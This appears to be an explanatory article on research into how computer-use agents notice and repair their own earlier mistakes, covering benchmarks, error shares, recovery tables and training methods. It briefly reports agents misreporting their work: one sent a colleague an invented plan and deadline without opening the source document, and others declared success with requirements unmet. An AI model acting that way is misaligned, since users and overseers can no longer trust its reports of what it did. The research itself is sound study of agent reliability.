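4. The harness resets the computer and replays the run until 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the error. It keeps the case only if the computer ends up in the same state as in the original run.
5. The agent receives the task and the replayed steps as its own history. It then has up to 100 more steps, and it attempts each case three times.

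This gave 2,250 test cases from 100 tasks. A language model judge reads the agent's first three passages of reasoning after the takeover and decides whether the agent has recognised a problem in the earlier work. The agent does not have to name the exact mistake. A second judge decides whether the agent met each of the task's criteria. On a sample of 80 tasks, the second judge agreed with people 94% of the time and never passed a task that people had failed. The study does not report a similar check for the first judge.

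### Wrong decisions and late evidence

Most of the root-cause errors were wrong decisions, and relatively few were wrong clicks. Planning and perception together account for 57.3%.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 36.1% | An agent counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, then ordered nine trophies. |
| Stopping | 23.5% | An agent reports success with requirements unmet, or runs out of steps. |
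| Planning | 21.2% | An agent needed a wage figure from the latest tax return. It opened the 2023 return, although the 2024 one was on the same page. |
| Execution | 19.1% | An agent typed a post without selecting the text box, so the text went into the browser's search bar. |

Some of these errors do harm that no later step can undo. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to open a project document, summarise it and email the summary to a colleague for approval. It never opened the document, and instead sent the colleague an invented work plan, list of collaborators and deadline of 26 June.

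Evidence of an error typically appeared late, with a median delay of 17 steps, and 78.1% of errors took at least three steps to show. In 60% of the runs where the error became explicit, it did so only at the final step. An agent that waits for something to look wrong will often find its mistake only after it has finished or run out of steps.

Long failures can also happen when the evidence is visible. One agent tried to type a command into a terminal, but the text never arrived. Although the terminal showed an empty prompt, the agent believed the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row. Unlike Kimi-K3, which needed to go back and check an old assumption, this agent needed to reconsider its explanation of the current screen.

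### Recognising a mistake without repairing it

Each cell in the table gives the share of mistakes the agent recognised, followed by its Pass@3, both in percent. The columns show how many steps after the error the agent took over.

| Agent | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.1 / 20.1 | 26.7 / 24.3 | 32.3 / 20.9 | 28.6 / 20.1 | 16.2 / 25.5 | 21.0 / 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9 / 0.0 | 44.0 / 0.0 | 39.1 / 4.5 | 22.7 / 5.3 | 18.8 / 7.7 | 27.3 / 0.0 |
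| Kimi-K3 | 13.9 / 11.6 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 10.0 / 7.4 | 11.1 / 11.8 | 18.5 / 23.1 | 15.0 / 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 24.7 / 6.4 | 28.3 / 6.1 | 30.3 / 4.4 | 30.4 / 3.7 | 32.7 / 4.6 | 21.8 / 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25.8 / 1.2 | 21.4 / 0.0 | 23.9 / 0.0 | 18.5 / 0.0 | 14.3 / 0.0 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 26.1 / 0.9 | 20.4 / 0.0 | 22.4 / 0.0 | 14.1 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 0.0 | 19.4 / 0.0 |

Opus 4.8 shows the gap between noticing and repairing mistakes most clearly. Five steps after the error, it recognised 44.0% of its mistakes, the highest figure in the table, but completed none of the tasks. GPT-5.5 recognised fewer of its mistakes but completed more tasks. It earned 55% to 69% of the available points on average, so many of its failed attempts still did a good part of the work.

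An agent's success at ordinary tasks did not reliably predict how often it noticed its own mistakes. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the original MyPCBench tasks in at least one of three runs, but it never recognised more than 18.5% of its mistakes. OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% of those tasks and recognised between 14.1% and 26.1% of its mistakes.

Hu and colleagues then divided the runs by whether the agent had recognised a problem. On average across the six agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent recognised a problem succeeded, compared with 12.2% of the other runs. Agents that recognised a problem often left the wrong data in place or repaired only some of its consequences. Agents that didn't recognise one almost always continued without checking their earlier work.

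The 3.4-point gap roughly measures how much noticing a mistake helps. Agents may notice the mistakes that are easiest to repair, which would widen the gap. But the judge reads only the first three passages of reasoning, so an agent that finds its mistake at its tenth step counts as not having noticed. This would narrow the gap.

These percentages are also not comparable with those in the table. The best agent succeeded in 34.7% of the runs where it noticed a problem and 31.1% of the others, yet no Pass@3 in the table exceeds 25.5%. Under the same grading, an agent's success rate over three attempts couldn't be lower than its rate on one. The individual runs were probably graded by an automatic check of the final state, while Pass@3 requires a language model to judge that the agent met every criterion.

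### Why noticing can rise while repair falls

Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon hotel chooses June when the user wanted May. Five steps later, it has a list of hotels with June prices, and nothing on the page looks wrong. Twenty-five steps later, it may have reserved a room, entered the stay in the user's calendar and drafted an email to a travelling companion. The wrong month now appears in three places, so the agent has more chances to notice that it doesn't match the request.

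But the agent also has more to fix. The screenshot of the date picker is no longer in its context window, so it has to infer where the error began from the consequences. It might correct the email but leave the room booked for June.

Hu and colleagues offer this explanation for the change in results between 20 and 25 steps, when the screenshot of the root-cause error dropped out of the history. GPT-5.5 recognised more of its mistakes (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern.

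This evidence comes from very few test cases. GPT-5.5 supplied only 69 across all six delays, and Opus 4.8 supplied 139. Opus 4.8's fall from 7.7% to zero could reflect a single task, since 7.7% is one in 13. Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B recognised fewer mistakes at 25 steps than at 20, which doesn't fit the explanation. EvoCUA-32B's results support the explanation better at shorter delays, where it supplied many more cases. As the delay increased from 0 to 15 steps, its recognition rate rose from 24.7% to 30.4% and its Pass@3 fell from 6.4% to 3.7%.

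The columns also contain different mistakes. A case 25 steps after the error exists only if the original run lasted that long and the error had not become explicit earlier. There are 602 cases at 0 steps and 231 at 25, and the later ones are the errors that stayed hidden longest. The whole test is demanding because the agent always takes over before or just as the error became explicit in the original run, so it has to doubt its work without an obvious reason.

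### Hard tasks and selected mistakes

A root-cause error is by definition one that the agent never undid, so the test leaves out every mistake that an agent caught in time, such as Operator's choice of a blue blazer instead of a black one. The results cover only mistakes that the agent had already missed once, so they don't show that agents miss more than half of all their mistakes.

The agent had also failed every one of these tasks before, so part of the difficulty may come from the tasks rather than from recovery. Hu and colleagues did not check this by restarting the agent just before its mistake, but *CUADebug*, an anonymous conference submission, ran a similar test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld's desktop tasks. When the agent restarted one step before its root-cause error, with its history but no advice, it completed 13.9% of the tasks, compared with its usual OSWorld success rate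 of about 58%.

So even with the mistake removed, the agent performed far below its normal level. The restarted agent had only about 28 turns on average, which may have cut some runs short. Still, much of the poor performance in CUA-Recovery could come from tasks that are simply hard for that agent.

Some of the mistakes may be easier to overcome than they look. Running out of steps accounts for 12.7% of the root causes, and the takeover provides up to 100 more steps, which may be all the agent needs. The test is also easier than real use because experts removed every earlier mistake, while a real failed run may contain several.

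The table can't be used to rank the agents either, because each was tested on its own failures, and stronger agents fail on harder tasks. The three weakest agents supplied 83% of the cases, so any average over all the cases mostly describes those three.

Most of the simulated computer's applications are websites, so it is a reasonable test of web agents. But the sites are local copies where the agent is already logged in, and agents with a command line can change files without opening a page. The study also has no results for models newer than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5 completed about twice as many OSWorld 2.0 tasks as Opus 4.8, so its ability to recover may have improved too.

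### Shorter tasks and a shared set of mistakes

An earlier study, *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested every agent on the same mistakes. It turned failed OSWorld runs from 12 agents into 1,216 test cases. An agent takes over a run within five steps after the root-cause error and has 50 steps in total, including those already taken. For some of the agents, the table shows the percentage of errors they recognised and their average success rate (%) over three runs.

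| Agent | Errors recognised | Success 1 step later | Success 5 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.9 | 16.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6 | 44.2 | 29.1 |
| OpenCUA-32B | 50.3 | 37.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8 | 41.8 | 33.2 |

These agents did much better than those in CUA-Recovery, although most of them are older or smaller. Their tasks are shorter, and the errors are more recent. Another agent may also have made the mistake, so an agent may inherit it on a task it would normally complete. The contrast supports the suspicion that task difficulty explains part of the low scores in CUA-Recovery.

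In CUA-Recovery, the difference between noticing an error and repairing it is clearest in the results for GPT-5.1 with and without Jedi-7B. Jedi-7B is a small model that finds where to click, while GPT-5.1 does the planning. Adding it hardly changed how many errors the agent recognised, but it more than doubled the success rate. Without Jedi-7B, GPT-5.1 evidently recognised errors that it couldn't repair.

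Every agent in the study did worse five steps after the error than one step after it. Bu and colleagues suggest that this is because the computer's state is further from the goal and the record of wrong steps misleads the agent. The agents also recovered less often from planning errors and from misjudging their progress than from wrong clicks.

### Telling the agent what went wrong

If agents rarely find their own mistakes, another model or a person could find them. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, from ulab-uiuc, describes AgentErrorBench, a collection of failed runs with labelled causes. It has 100 runs from the household game ALFWorld, 50 from the online shop WebShop and 50 from GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The accompanying system, *AgentDebug*, looks for the root-cause error in a failed run and gives the agent corrective feedback for another attempt.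 This raised task success on the three tests by a relative 26%.

In *CUADebug*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retried desktop tasks either from just before its root-cause error or from the end of a failed 50-step run. The table shows its absolute success rate, in percent, with different kinds of help.

| Help the agent received | Restarting before the error | Continuing after the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 12.2 |
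| Its own diagnosis | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| A debugging agent's diagnosis | 28.5 | 21.5 |
| The same, with notes on similar failures | 29.9 | 25.9 |
| A person's diagnosis | 20.1 | 29.2 |

The agent's own diagnosis improved the success rate only a little, while one from an outside debugging agent roughly doubled it. The debugging agent inspects suspicious steps one at a time, comparing the screen before and after each action with what the original agent intended. It identified the exact root-cause step in only 25% to 29% of Claude's failures, so an approximate diagnosis seems to help too.

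The conditions were not well matched, because the instructions differed in format and the debugging agent in the third row chose its own restart point. These differences may explain why a person's diagnosis did worse than the debugging agent's in one column and better in the other. The evidence that an outside diagnosis helps is stronger than the evidence for the order of the last three rows.

Even when given a person's diagnosis of the mistake, agents failed in about seven in ten continued runs. In 73 of these runs the agent corrected the original mistake, but in 29 of those it then made a new serious one. This helps explain why recognizing a mistake did so little to improve success in CUA-Recovery, since an agent that has fixed its error still has to finish a hard task.

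All of these methods begin with a run that someone already knows has failed. If an agent wrongly reports that it has ordered a salad, the user has no reason to ask for a diagnosis. Hu and colleagues wrote a version of their test that warns the agent of a serious error somewhere in its history, but they report no results for it. Those results would show how much the warning alone helps an agent.

### Training on corrected mistakes

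Developers often train agents on successful runs, which contain few examples of putting something right. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R*, built such examples from the agent's own failures. One of their illustrations is an agent in a science game that has to boil water. It keeps trying to open the door to the kitchen when it should go through it. Their method works like this:

1. The agent explores many sequences of actions from the same starting point, so that some successful and failed runs share a beginning.
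2. The agent rereads a failed run and picks the first action that it can recognise as wrong.
3. The researchers cut the run there and insert a short prewritten thought, to the effect that the agent has made a mistake.
4. They attach the remainder of a successful run that has the same beginning.
5. They train the agent on these combined runs along with successful ones, then repeat the process with the improved agent.

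Cutting the run early matters because an agent that practises correction only at the end will learn to correct itself too late. As the agent improves, it should recognise errors sooner, so the cut moves earlier. Yuan and colleagues report a gain of 5.59% over other methods across WebShop and two text games.

The successful part of a combined run doesn't show the mistake's effects on the website, because it comes from a run in which the mistake never happened. In the kettle example, the agent could add a blue kettle to the cart, realise its error, and then continue with pages on which the cart contains only a black one. From this, it would learn to change course but not to remove the blue kettle.

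Bu and colleagues avoided this by returning the computer to the erroneous state and having an agent continue from there with advice. They compared sources of training data by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100,000 examples each time. The model recognised 15.6% of errors and recovered from 10.4% when trained only on human demonstrations without corrections. Those figures rose to 17.2% and 11.5% when a tenth of the examples showed people correcting their own slips, and to 26.6% and 19.5% when that tenth came from agents' mistakes instead.

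People and agents make different mistakes, which probably explains the difference. A person demonstrating a task knows the goal, and their mistakes are mostly misclicks. Hu and colleagues estimate that execution errors account for 84.3% of the root causes in AgentNet, the collection of human demonstrations in this comparison, and 19.1% of those in their agents' failures.

ReRail, the method Hu and colleagues used to build their test, also produces training examples. It takes failures on 377 other workflows and has Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from the damaged state with a hint. The first hint identifies the wrong step. If eight attempts fail, a second hint adds the evidence that the step was wrong. If eight more fail, a third adds the data that the step affected. If all 24 attempts fail, a teacher model gets one try. ReRail keeps the first continuation that completes the task and removes the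 hint, so the trained model has to notice the error by itself.

This gave 8,577 examples averaging 60 steps each. The control was the same model trained on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. The table shows the results in percent. The first three columns are averages over the model's own failures, and all completion figures are Pass@3.

| Training | Mistakes recognised | Partial score | Tasks completed | MyPCBench from the start | Odysseys from the start |
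|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 24.1 |
| Successful runs | 23.6 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 13.8 | 28.4 |
| Recoveries | 35.2 | 16.1 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 34.9 |

Training on recoveries raised recognition by about 15 points, while training on successful runs raised it by about 4, so most of the gain can't come from extra practice on the same workflows. Some of it might come from the teacher model, which made 3,350 attempts. The study does not specify which models produced the successful runs in the control.

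The trained model still rarely achieved a complete repair. It finished 1.9% of the tasks it took over, and none when 20 or more steps had followed the error. It did better with the failures of more capable agents. Taking over immediately after Kimi-K3's mistakes, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for Kimi-K3 itself. When the takeover came 20 steps after the mistake, Kimi-K3 did better, completing 23.1% compared with the trained model's 15.2%.

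Training can also make an agent doubt itself too much. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, success on OSWorld was highest, at 21.4%, when a tenth of the training steps involved reflection on an error. At three tenths, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no such steps. ReRail's training examples all contain a mistake, yet they also improved the model's performance on tasks that started without one. One possible reason is that each example continues to the end of the task, so most of its steps may be ordinary work.

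CUA-Recovery cannot measure how often agents flag errors where there are none, because every case contains an error. An agent that always questioned its earlier work would get a perfect recognition score. Hu and colleagues do not report their trained model's rate of false alarms. On a live site, a false alarm could lead an agent to cancel a correct booking and make it again at a higher price.
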